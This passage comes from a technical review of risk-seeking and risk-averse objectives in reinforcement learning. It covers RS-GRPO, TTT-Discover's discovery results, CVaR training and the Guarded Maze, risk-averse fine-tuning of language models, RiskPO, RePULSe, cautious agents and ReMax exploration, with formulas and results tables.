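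The effect on individual problems resembles the prompt interference described in the previous section, but on a smaller scale. About 8% of problems were never solved after mean training but were solved in up to 40% of attempts after RS-GRPO, while 3% showed the reverse. Another 3% were solved in every attempt after mean training but not after RS-GRPO, and 1% showed the reverse.

In tests with β at 0, 2, 4 and 8, models trained with larger values solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. Jiang and colleagues chose β = 2 as the best compromise. RS-GRPO didn't always expand the range of problems a model could solve. With hundreds of attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B did at least as well before RS-GRPO training as after it. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy for these models was too far from their starting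 policy.

### Training on the problem to be solved

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model on one open problem and returns the best solution found during training. RS-GRPO, by contrast, produces a model for later use on other problems. The problems given to TTT-Discover all have graded scores, such as the speed of a program or the tightness of a mathematical bound. A TTT-Discover run has 50 training steps with 512 attempts each (25,600 in all) and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

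Graded scores are awkward for ordinary training because an important improvement may barely change the score. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 may be a breakthrough, but a score based on inverse runtime rises by only about 5%, far less than the difference between a broken program and a working one. The exponential objective can magnify this small difference, but no fixed β suits a whole run. A large β makes training unstable early on, when a few attempts score far above the rest, while a small β leaves almost no signal later, when all the scores are close.

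TTT-Discover therefore recalculates β for every group of 64 attempts that share a starting point. Each attempt's share of the weight is proportional to e^(βr), and the program raises β until the KL divergence of these shares from equal shares reaches ln 2. (KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it equals ln 2 here when half the attempts split all the weight equally.) If one attempt beats 63 tied ones, it gets about 31% of the weight, whether it leads by 1 or by 0.001. Rescaling the scores no longer changes the weights, so the choice of units doesn't matter.

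The search is optimistic too. Most attempts modify an earlier solution instead of starting afresh, and the program picks the solution s to build on by the highest value of

$$Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Q(s) is the best score among the solutions produced directly from s, or the score of s itself if nothing has been built on it yet. A solution that led to 63 broken programs and one excellent program therefore has a higher Q than one that led to 64 decent ones. Earlier methods of this type used the average score instead. The remaining term favours solutions that rank high in the archive, through P(s), and those that have seldom been expanded. In this term, n(s) counts the expansions of s and its descendants, T counts all expansions, and c sets the term's strength.

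The results span mathematics, programming for graphics chips, algorithm contests and biology. The fourth column gives the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training or reuse.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
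| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program, H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Matrix program, A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
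| Denoising of single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

These were new records on every row except the second autocorrelation inequality, but the margins varied widely. The A100 program runs in less than half the time of the best human entry. The geometry program won by 65 points out of 567,000 and was developed from an AI-written program that would already have placed fifth. On denoising, OpenEvolve, an open-source search program that leaves the model unchanged, scored 0.70 with the same number of attempts. On two circle-packing problems, TTT-Discover only matched the best known results.

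### How much the objective contributes

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method with parts switched off, using the matrix program for the H100 chip. The figures below come from their own timings, which differ a little from the official leaderboard's.

| Training objective | Starting point of each attempt | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Chosen by best descendant | 1,203 |
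| Exponential, β = 2 | Chosen by best descendant | 1,484 |
| Mean | Chosen by best descendant | 1,986 |
| No training | Chosen by best descendant | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Mean | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions accounts for most of the improvement. With that reuse in place, training on the mean adds little, while the adaptive exponential objective cuts the remaining time by about 40%, enough to beat the best human time. Without reuse, the objective brings almost no improvement. These results come from one problem, with apparently one run per version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

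Later systems beat some of the records by other means. *Aster* (2026), published a month later, lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380874 in 40 iterations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, kept the search of TTT-Discover but replaced training with a written memory. The model records lessons from failures and ideas from improvements, and reads them before later attempts. With gpt-oss-120b, this reached 0.380862 on the Erdős problem, against 0.380945 with neither memory nor training. Their method also beat the published results of test-time training on all five mathematical problems they tried, and used 83% to 85% less computation in the runs they measured. Risk-seeking training is therefore one way to exploit rare successes, but for these problems perhaps not the one that needs the least computation.

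### Too little exploration

An objective that favours the best episodes doesn't by itself keep a model's attempts varied. On a single problem where each solution has a fixed score, the optimal policy under the exponential objective produces the highest-scoring solution every time. Variety helps only while the model is still searching, and exponential weights can remove that variety before the search is over.

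*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) reports this narrowing in small TTT-Discover runs with an 8-billion-parameter model. Riaz and colleagues sorted valid solutions into families by algorithm or construction. By the last of six rounds, a single family made up 82% to 93% of the valid attempts on each of four problems. The researchers attribute such narrowing to training on expected reward, but their baseline already used the exponential objective, so changing the objective had not eliminated it.

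Their remedy is to train five small sets of added parameters on top of the same frozen model. Attempts get a bonus where the five versions disagree about what to write next, since disagreement suggests something the model hasn't learned yet. The bonus grows with β, and a further term keeps the five versions from becoming identical. Without that term, their disagreement almost disappeared within two rounds.

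The new version retained at least three families on every problem and improved the best score on three of the four problems. On circle packing, the total radius rose from 2.6302 to 2.6359, while the Erdős score fell by 0.03%. Because there was one run per problem and only 64 attempts per round, the evidence is much stronger for the loss of variety than for the gains in score.

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *CURIO*. A solution that scores poorly now may be a few changes away from an excellent one, but exponential weighting can leave it with too few further attempts. They therefore added a curiosity bonus. A small network predicts how the language model's internal state will change after each word, and the language model gets a bonus for changes that are hard to predict, but only where it chose a word other than its most likely one. The bonus shrinks as training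 goes on.

Feng and colleagues compared this curiosity bonus with TTT-Discover at the full budget of 25,600 attempts, averaging three runs for each of three model sizes. The bonus improved the average result on five of six mathematical problems at every size and tied on circle packing. The largest gain was on the Hadamard matrix problem, where the biggest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. However, Feng and colleagues chose the bonus strength for most problems from tests on those same problems, which somewhat favours the bonus, and they don't report how much results varied between runs. Their strongest bonus did worse than no bonus on some problems. Their measure of variety is crude because it compares the length, line count and characters of programs, which cannot distinguish a new idea from a rewritten one.

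A rule can also be so strict that it leaves too little to learn from. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared rewards for test-time training on three tasks, on a scale where 0 is the starting baseline and 1 is the best human result. Rewarding only new records gave an average of 0.29, as did a graded reward that gave its top reward to scores above a fixed threshold of 0.80. The average rose to 1.03 when the top reward went instead to attempts at or above what appears to be the 70th percentile of their group. New records are rare, and a fixed threshold is out of reach on some problems and trivial on others. A threshold that moves with the group always leaves some attempts above it, as does the batch threshold used by Petersen and colleagues.

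### Why recklessness costs little here

In all the discovery experiments, the product is a formula, a program or a mathematical construction, and nobody deploys the policy that produced it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that such a policy can score very low on average, as long as it sets a record once.

Failures also do little harm. A program that crashes, runs too long or breaks a constraint scores 0, and the search continues with only some computing time lost, so that score doesn't leave out any real damage.

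The scores are also mostly repeatable. Anyone can recompute the bound that a mathematical construction proves and get the same number, so the highest of 25,600 scores reflects a better construction rather than a lucky measurement. Program timings vary more. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed their programs for a second chip-programming contest on three machines of the same type, and a different program was fastest on each. None was significantly faster than the best human entry. Because they had only one artefact to judge, they could at least repeat the timing before drawing a conclusion.

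Noise matters more if a method stores its highest scores. Petersen and colleagues added random noise to the scores in one test. Their method, which computes a new threshold for every batch, kept recovering the formula even at high noise levels. A rival method that trained on a stored list of the best formulas so far relied increasingly on luck, because a formula with a lucky score can stay on the list. TTT-Discover's archive could have the same weakness in a noisy environment.

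Favouring the best-scoring episode helps only to the extent that the score reflects the real goal. The organisers of the matrix-program contest praised the winning code but warned that its lower numerical precision, which the rules allowed, could cause instability in full workloads. A biologist who reviewed the denoising program cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to better biological insight. Such gaps between the score and the real goal matter more when selecting the highest-scoring of thousands of attempts, and a faulty checker makes them worse.

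## What do agents learn when the worst episodes count most?

A driving agent can injure someone on a single bad trip, whereas a failed attempt in a discovery run only wastes some computing time. For jobs like driving, researchers often train on the worst episodes, usually by maximising CVaR, the average score of the lowest-scoring few percent. Plain CVaR training can teach an agent to do nothing, because the update leaves out its successes. Modified versions have made bad outcomes milder with little loss in average score. When the episodes come from many different tasks, training on the worst of them mostly shifts effort toward hard tasks, as best-of-k training also does.

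### The CVaR policy gradient

The standard method comes from Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. The agent makes N attempts, and only the worst fraction α enters the update:

$$\nabla_\theta \text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q_\alpha} (R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here R_i is the score of attempt i, and the threshold q̂ is the highest score within the worst fraction α. Suppose α is 5% and the five lowest of 100 scores are −90, −70, −55, −40 and −32. The threshold is −32, and subtracting it from each of these scores gives weights of −58, −38, −23, −8 and 0. The other 95 attempts have no influence.

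An ordinary policy gradient is correct on average with any constant baseline. The CVaR gradient needs the score at the cutoff for the worst fraction of attempts as its baseline, because a change in the policy also changes which attempts fall into that fraction. Tamar and colleagues show that without this baseline the error can be arbitrarily large. If all scores were positive, for example, an update with no baseline would reinforce the actions in the worst attempts.

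The formula mirrors the one for training on the best fraction, where the weights are positive or zero and the update makes good behaviour more likely. In CVaR training, attempts in the worst fraction have negative or zero weights, so the update can only discourage what went badly. Better behaviour becomes more likely only because probabilities must sum to one.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a small maze to show where this fails. The agent gains 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, with step losses capped at 32 points in total. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes away a random number of points, 32 on average. The long route avoids the zone. The agent sees its own position but not whether a guard is there.

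The guard's fee lowers the score on the short route by 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average. The detour lowers it by about 8, judging by the scores of agents that learned each route, so the short route has the higher mean. CVaR at 5% favors the detour because in the worst 5% of trips through the zone, the fee exceeds 44 points and averages about 76.

| Training method | Average score | Worst 5% | What the agent does |
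|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 | Takes the short route |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 | Never reaches the goal |
| Modified CVaR method | 2 | −7 | Takes the long route |

The CVaR agent learned to avoid the guard, and its worst 5% of episodes score better than the ordinary agent's. But it also stopped pursuing the goal, even though the long route would have scored far higher on the measure it was trained on.

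### Why success never counts

At the start of training, the agent reached the goal by the short route in about 70% of attempts and by the long route in about 10%. CVaR training soon discouraged the short route, and the share of long-route attempts rose to as much as 50%. The updates used none of those attempts because none was among the worst 5%, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success".

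An agent that learns only from its worst attempts can still find good behaviour by elimination, as long as some bad attempts score lower than others. In the maze, elimination led the agent to wander until the step charge ran out, which gave a score of exactly −32. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of such attempts. In those batches, every score in the worst 5% equalled the threshold, so every weight was zero and the gradient vanished. Leftover momentum in the optimiser caused most later changes, and by the thirtieth batch as many as 90% of attempts reached neither the guard nor the goal.

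The objective is flat there, so better sampling would not have revealed a gradient. If a quarter of all attempts score −32, the worst 5% average −32 however the rest score, so a small improvement anywhere leaves the CVaR unchanged.

Greenberg and colleagues also bound the chance of escape. Suppose a share β of attempts tie for the lowest score, with β larger than α. The chance that any of the next n updates looks beyond the tied scores is at most

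$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With 400 attempts per batch, β at 25% and α at 5%, the chance of an escape over a million updates is less than one in ten million. About 100 attempts in each batch would tie, and an escape requires fewer than 20 ties. Larger batches make an escape even less likely, because their proportions tend to be closer to the true ones.

The problem also occurs with methods other than policy gradients. A CVaR version of a method that learns the whole distribution of future scores ended at −32 in the maze too.

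### Tightening the rule gradually

One remedy is to start with the ordinary average and become pessimistic later. Greenberg and colleagues use all attempts in the first update, then shrink the share linearly to the worst 5% over the first 200 of 250 updates, so that successes on the long route count early in training.

On its own, this schedule produced an agent that took the short route. The rule favours that route while it is close to the mean, and by the time it is strict enough to penalise the guard's fees, the agent no longer tries the long route. Starting from a fully trained ordinary agent fails for the same reason.

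The modified method in the table therefore adds a sampler that learns which conditions produce low scores and creates those conditions more often, which here means more guards and higher fees. The agent often meets bad conditions but still learns from its successes in them. Neither part of the method worked on its own.

Each over-sampled attempt gets a smaller weight to correct for its frequency. Exact weights would cancel the over-sampling on average, but Greenberg and colleagues keep every weight between 1/5 and 5. This limit gives the most heavily penalized encounters too much weight, which may explain some of the extra caution. The sampler also requires developers to control the training conditions. They can add guards to a simulated maze, for example, but they can't choose when emergencies happen on a public road.

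The other two tests used the worst 1% of episodes. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car as closely as it safely could, and that car braked hard in about 4% of trips. Plain CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on the worst 1%, and its agent stayed too far back. The modified method reduced losses in the worst 1% by 28% compared with both, and avoided the ordinary agent's rare collisions.

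In the last test, the agents rented servers to handle requests, which surged in about one episode in 72. The ordinary agent normally ran four servers and the CVaR agent always ran eight. The agent trained with the modified method ran five and added more during a surge. Its cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% below the ordinary agent's and 17% below the CVaR agent's, while its average cost was only 7% above the ordinary agent's.

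Those figures imply that plain CVaR training cut the worst costs here by about a third but raised the average cost by about 60%. Waiting times vary continuously, so scores rarely tie, which may be why training made progress here while the maze agent got stuck. In all three domains, plain CVaR training produced an overly cautious policy, and a less cautious one also had better worst cases.

### Risk-averse language models

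Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied gradual tightening to two older models, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. The models continued texts from their openings. A scoring program rewarded positive sentiment in film reviews and low toxicity in Wikipedia comments and general web text.

Training began with models that had already learned from positive examples, so good outputs were common from the start. For GPT-2, the first 30 updates used all 128 continuations in each batch. The share used then shrank to the worst 40% for reviews and the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments. In the table, higher scores are better, and "worst prompts" are the most negative or toxic openings.

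| Task and model | Worst prompts, ordinary | Worst prompts, risk-averse | All prompts, ordinary | All prompts, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

Scores on the worst prompts rose in every row. The GPT-2 scores on the worst prompts are averages of three runs, and all other figures come from a single run. GPT-2's gain on reviews is only suggestive because the runs varied so much (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51). Its gain on each of the two toxicity tasks is several times the variation between runs.

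The higher averages are surprising, because ordinary training optimises the average. But both kinds of training also penalise drift from the starting model, and the table leaves out that penalty. The risk-averse models predicted real text slightly less well, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. They may have scored higher simply because they drifted further, in which case ordinary training with a weaker penalty might match them.

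Chaudhary and colleagues also depart from the CVaR gradient by running a standard training algorithm on the lowest-scoring continuations, with a learned prediction of the score as its baseline. This helps because a continuation that does well given a bad opening can get a positive weight, so the model isn't limited to learning by elimination.

Each continuation in a batch starts from its own prompt, so the lowest-scoring ones are largely continuations of hostile prompts. In the maze, all attempts were at the same task, so the worst ones included unlucky attempts. The language models were in effect trained on hard prompts, which explains why they improved on them. But that improvement is weak evidence that they became less likely to produce a rare bad output from a harmless prompt.

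### Why RiskPO's pessimism resembles best-of-k

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) credits a risk-averse objective with helping models solve more problems and reports that a risk-seeking version did worse. The same distinction resolves the apparent contradiction with the earlier sections, where optimistic objectives had that benefit.

The method ranks bundles of answers rather than attempts at a single question. Each bundle contains one answer to each of several questions, usually five, and its score is the number of correct answers. The program tracks the 20th and 80th percentiles of bundle scores from batch to batch and uses them as thresholds. Scores below the lower threshold get extra weight, those in between get normal weight, and the training ignores differences above the upper threshold. A low score can come from unlucky answers, but because the thresholds carry over between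 batches, it often means the questions were hard.

Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 4 correct answers, and scores below the lower one count double. Bundles with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 correct answers then get advantages of −5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. One more correct answer is worth 2 if the other four are all wrong, nothing if they are all right, and 1 otherwise. If the model solves each of the five questions with probability p, the average value of a correct answer is

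$$1+(1-p)^4-p^4$$

This falls as p rises, as the weight under pass@k does. The table compares the weights on easy and hard questions, including those for a mirrored, risk-seeking version of the same example:

| Objective | What it ranks | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | Attempts at one question | 0.0005 | 3.28 |
| pass^5 | Attempts at one question | 3.28 | 0.0005 |
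| RiskPO | Bundles of questions | 0.34 | 1.66 |
| RiskPO, risk-seeking version | Bundles of questions | 1.66 | 0.34 |

Optimism about attempts at one question and pessimism across questions both favour hard questions. The risk-seeking version that Ren and colleagues tested favours easy questions, as pass^5 does, so its poor results are not evidence against pass@k training. Even in this example, RiskPO favours hard questions much less strongly than pass@5 does, and the effect is weaker still in real bundles because they mix easy and hard questions.

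The training curves fit this account. On the MATH benchmark, the risk-seeking version was ahead for the first 50 steps but then improved only from about 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version went from 52% to 56%. Easy questions offer quick gains that soon run out. The risk-seeking version also lost most of its entropy, while the risk-averse version's entropy stayed steady after an initial drop. Ren and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's confidence on easy questions. It tends to be confident when it answers them correctly, so rewarding those answers further makes it even more confident.

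RiskPO also outperformed two other training methods on average across six mathematics benchmarks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with RiskPO scored 46.7% at pass@1, against 40.4% with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and 43.9% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. RiskPO's lead over GRPO widened from pass@1 to pass@16 on the two benchmarks where Ren and colleagues compared them. Its lead over DAPO is less secure, because about 60% of it comes from two contests with 30 problems each, where RiskPO solved three more problems in total.

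Bundling questions was essential because a single pass-or-fail answer has only two possible scores, which leaves almost nothing to rank. With only one question per bundle, the average on two easier benchmarks fell from 68.3% to 65.8%, below the 66.6% of group relative policy optimisation.

When every answer to a question is wrong, that question contributes nothing on average to RiskPO's training, although Ren and colleagues also argue that bundles provide a signal in this case. Bundling does make the advantages nonzero, but they differ only because of the other questions in the bundle and carry no information about which wrong answer was closer. Like pass@k training, RiskPO therefore needs a first success from somewhere else.

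### Bad outputs that training rarely sees

Ranking prompts by difficulty does little to fix a model that usually answers a harmless prompt well but very occasionally answers it terribly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that ordinary training directly discourages a bad output only when the model produces it. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in only about 4% of batches of 400. As the model improves, its remaining failures appear less often in training. CVaR training on the model's own samples has the same problem.

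Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find those failures. The second model aims to produce an output y with probability proportional to

$$p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where p(y) is the main model's probability of writing y and r(y) is its score. These are the exponential weights of the previous section with the sign reversed, so they favour outputs that score badly but that the main model might still write. The main model then gets its usual update plus a push away from what the second model found.

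In a toy test with one prompt and two-token outputs, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. Ordinary training lowered it quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe lowered it much further, with almost the same average reward.

They then trained models with 135 million and about one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe gave the smaller model a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs where bad outputs were already rare, and the larger model improved more broadly. Both models also seemed to resist an automated attack better, though that test used only ten prompts.

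All methods were allowed the same number of samples, but RePULSe used half of them on the second model, so its main model got half as many updates. This mattered little because the main models had nearly stopped improving. In settings where the models could still improve a lot, ordinary methods with twice the updates did much better than RePULSe. The second model is also a hazard in itself because it is meant to write harmful text.

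### Caution in unfamiliar situations

All these methods learn from bad scores that occurred in training, but an agent may also meet something it has never seen and has no scores for. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to such cases.

In the simplest task, an agent looks at a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Naming the digit correctly earns 1, naming it incorrectly earns 0, and the eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothes or letters instead. The rewards involve no luck, so a method that is pessimistic only about luck would behave like an ordinary one.

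Mohammedalamen and colleagues train many neural networks to predict the reward, each with a different random start. The networks' predictions are similar for digits, which they were trained on, but differ for unfamiliar pictures. To choose a policy, the method repeatedly draws N networks and improves the policy's average reward under the k networks that predict the lowest reward for it. This approximates CVaR at the fraction k/N, taken over possible reward functions instead of over episodes. For example, the networks' predictions for calling a shoe a "5" might range from 0 to 1 and average 0.4, while all of them predict 0.25 for asking for help. An agent that uses the average prediction answers "5", while an agent that uses the lowest of 20 predictions asks for help.

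With the most pessimistic setting, the lowest of 20, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters, compared with about 2% and 1% after ordinary training. It asked on less than 2% of familiar digits. Most of the letters on which it didn't ask look like digits, such as o, s and l. When one policy had to do well on all the clothing pictures together, the rate fell to 29%, because the method then selected for networks that were pessimistic on average over the pictures rather than about each one.

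The agent can also find a cautious action that nobody has labeled as cautious. In one variant, every answer has the same average payoff under random guessing, but answering with a higher digit earns more when right and loses more when wrong. Pessimistic agents chose lower digits for unfamiliar pictures. When a signal showed whether help was available, they asked for help only when it was available and otherwise gave low-stakes answers.

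In a driving task that required planning over several steps, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but also on it during the test. The ordinary agents kept driving at almost full speed. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, because some of their networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it.

This caution depends on what the agent has learned. With noisy rewards and only 1% of the digit images, pessimism did not lead agents to ask for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help gives a reliable reward. With 10% of the images, agents asked even more readily than with all of them. The method also covers only uncertainty about rewards and assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world, but a driver that has never seen snow would know neither the rewards nor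 the effects of its actions.

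## Is trying the unknown the same as betting on luck?

An agent that tries an unfamiliar action and an agent that bets on a long shot both accept a probable low score for the chance of a high one. But after enough attempts, the explorer learns what the action is worth and adopts or drops it, while the gambler keeps betting at the same odds. A best-of-k objective can produce either behaviour. It rewards exploration if the maximum is taken over the true average values of several actions, which the agent doesn't yet know, and this incentive fades as the agent learns. If the maximum is instead taken over individual scores that depend partly on luck, the objective can keep rewarding variance forever.

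### The same odds under ignorance and under luck

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) defines the two kinds of uncertainty. Luck is noise in the environment that remains however well the agent understands the task. Ignorance is the agent's lack of knowledge about the environment, which should shrink with experience.

Consider again the cautious strategy from the first section, which always scores 0.6, and two versions of the bold one. In the first version, the bold strategy is an untested method that either always scores 1 or always scores 0, and the agent gives it a 30% chance of being the good kind. In the second, the agent knows that each bold attempt scores 1 with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A single first attempt has the same odds in both versions. Now let the agent make three independent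 picks and maximise the best of them:

| Bold strategy | Maximum over | Best share of bold picks at the start | After a bold 0 | After a bold 1 | Long-run average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested method | True averages | 35% | 0% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Known odds | True averages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Known odds | Individual scores | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0.41 |

The untested method is worth trying because one attempt shows whether it works. If it does, the agent scores 1 from then on, and if it fails, the agent returns to 0.6, for an average of 0.72 over the two possibilities. When the odds are already known, the agent learns nothing from a bold pick, yet an agent that maximises the best individual score makes bold picks 62% of the time and loses almost a third of its average score.

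When scores contain no luck, as in most of the discovery experiments, the two maxima are the same.

### ReMax: the best of several unknown averages

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, turned the first kind of maximum into a training objective called ReMax:

$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \Pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{A_1,\dots,A_M \sim \pi}\left[\max(\mu_{A_1}, \dots, \mu_{A_M})\right]\right]$$

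Here μ lists the true average value of every action, and Π is the agent's belief about those values. The policy π picks M actions, and the objective is the highest true average among them.

In their simplest example, one of two arms is worth 1 and the other 0. Arm 1 is the good one with probability 0.75. If the policy picks arm 1 with probability p, the objective is

$$J_M(p) = 0.75\left(1-(1-p)^M\right) + 0.25\left(1-p^M\right)$$

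With M = 1, the best policy always picks arm 1 and scores 0.75. With M = 2, the formula simplifies to 0.25 + 1.5p − p², which peaks at 0.8125 when p = 0.75. Picking arm 1 twice would score 0.75, because both picks fail when arm 1 is the bad one. With M = 5, the best policy picks arm 1 57% of the time and scores 0.97.

For M = 2, the best share always equals the agent's belief. If the agent is 95% sure that arm 1 is better, it should pick that arm 95% of the time, and once it is certain, it should always pick it. Thompson sampling, a classic exploration method, follows the same rule here. It draws one possible set of values from the belief and takes the action that would be best if they were true. For larger M, exploration lasts longer but still stops once the agent is certain. When the values are known to be 0 and 1, the objective is the same as pass@M, which always favours the better arm.

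ReMax also directs exploration toward unknowns with a large upside. Suppose one arm is worth 2 for certain, while the other is worth α with probability 1/α and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is always 1. With M = 2, the best policy under ReMax ignores the second arm if α is 2 or less, picks it 25% of the time if α is 4, and picks it 31% of the time if α is 10. In the comparison by Nishimori and colleagues, a policy trained with an entropy bonus picks the second arm 27% of the time for every α.

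They also tested ReMax on ten-armed problems with noisy rewards, where the agent updated its belief after each of 1,000 choices. Its regret, the total shortfall against always choosing the best arm, grew more and more slowly, at a rate similar to Thompson sampling's, so exploration declined even though the rewards stayed noisy. But in these problems, no arm combined a lower average reward with a better chance of a high one. In one version rewards were pass-or-fail, and in the other every arm had the same spread, so even an agent that maximised its best individual reward would have preferred the arm with the highest average.

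### ReMax in games

In a long game, an agent usually can't return to the same position and try another move. Nishimori and colleagues therefore use a critic, a network that predicts the average future score of each move, to calculate the value of the best of several imagined moves. They added this to PPO, a standard policy gradient method, and called the result RePPO. The number of imagined moves, m, doesn't have to be a whole number, so training can be only slightly optimistic.

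On MinAtar, four simplified Atari games, RePPO did best with m between 1.2 and 1.4 and outperformed PPO with added exploration bonuses. Scores fell at m = 2 and m = 3. Craftax, a large survival game that keeps revealing new areas, was a closer contest:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| PPO, no entropy bonus | 9.31% |
| PPO, entropy bonus | 11.85% |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 11.87% |
| RePPO, m = 1.4 | 10.79% |

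The PPO figures are for the version with the same type of critic as RePPO. Without an entropy bonus, RePPO did as well as PPO with one, but no better. On ten full Atari games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the best values of m were 0.9 and 1.0, and PPO did better without an entropy bonus than with one. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that these games may need relatively little exploration.

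These results show that a mild maximum keeps a policy varied, but they don't show that the agents sought out the unknown. RePPO has no explicit model of its uncertainty and relies on changes in the critic's predictions during training. Even with fixed predictions, m above 1 slows the policy's convergence, which keeps it random for longer. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour in their games looked more like this undirected randomness than a planned search for information.

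RePPO can also reward some luck. Its update measures how far an action beats the best of the other imagined picks and counts any shortfall as zero. In theory, this comparison should use the action's true average score, but RePPO uses an estimate from a single episode. Suppose the best alternative is worth 0.6 and a gamble scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's true average is 0.3, so its improvement should count as zero. But single episodes beat 0.6 by 0.4 three times in ten, which gives an average improvement of 0.12. RePPO reduces this error by blending observed rewards with the critic's predictions, and values of m close to 1 should keep its effect small.

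### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

ReMax is a recent relative of an older principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent values each option near the top of the range that the evidence allows, and then acts on those values. If the option is as good as hoped, the agent has found something useful. If it isn't, the low scores bring the estimate down and the agent moves on. (The argument assumes that the agent survives the disappointment and can try again.)

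*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) applies the principle using the exponential objective of RS-GRPO, with 1/τ in place of β, so a variance of σ² earns a bonus of σ²/(2τ). RS-GRPO uses the variance of the scores, whereas the variance in O'Donoghue's method measures the agent's uncertainty about the environment. His analysis assumes that this variance is inversely proportional to the number of visits.

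With τ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.2 after the first visit, the bonus is 0.2. It falls to 0.02 after ten visits and 0.002 after a hundred. If 0.2 were instead the variance of the scores themselves, the bonus would stay at 0.2 no matter how many visits there were.

O'Donoghue also adjusts τ automatically. The policy maximises the optimistic value while a second process chooses the τ that minimises it, so the agent is no more optimistic than necessary. For environments small enough to list every situation and action, he proves that total regret grows at most as the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes reliable estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks.

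Errors in those estimates can make optimism harmful even when the environment involves no luck. A network overrates some actions by accident, and an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to pick one of those. Many methods therefore train two critics and use the lower prediction. Moskovitz and colleagues compared an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same agent on two simulated robots. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and the pessimistic version did better on Hopper, a one-legged one. They concluded that no fixed degree of optimism suits every task or every stage of training. They built an agent that measures how much its two critics disagree and learns during training whether to raise or lower its value estimates in response.

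### A gamble the agent fully understands

Ávila Pires and colleagues trained agents on a small grid where exploration cannot explain a preference for risk. The agent moves only right or down and makes three moves. Some squares pay 1 for certain, and others pay 1.5 or nothing with equal probability. The routes differ in how many of these gambling squares they cross. Ignoring a slight discount on later rewards, they pay:

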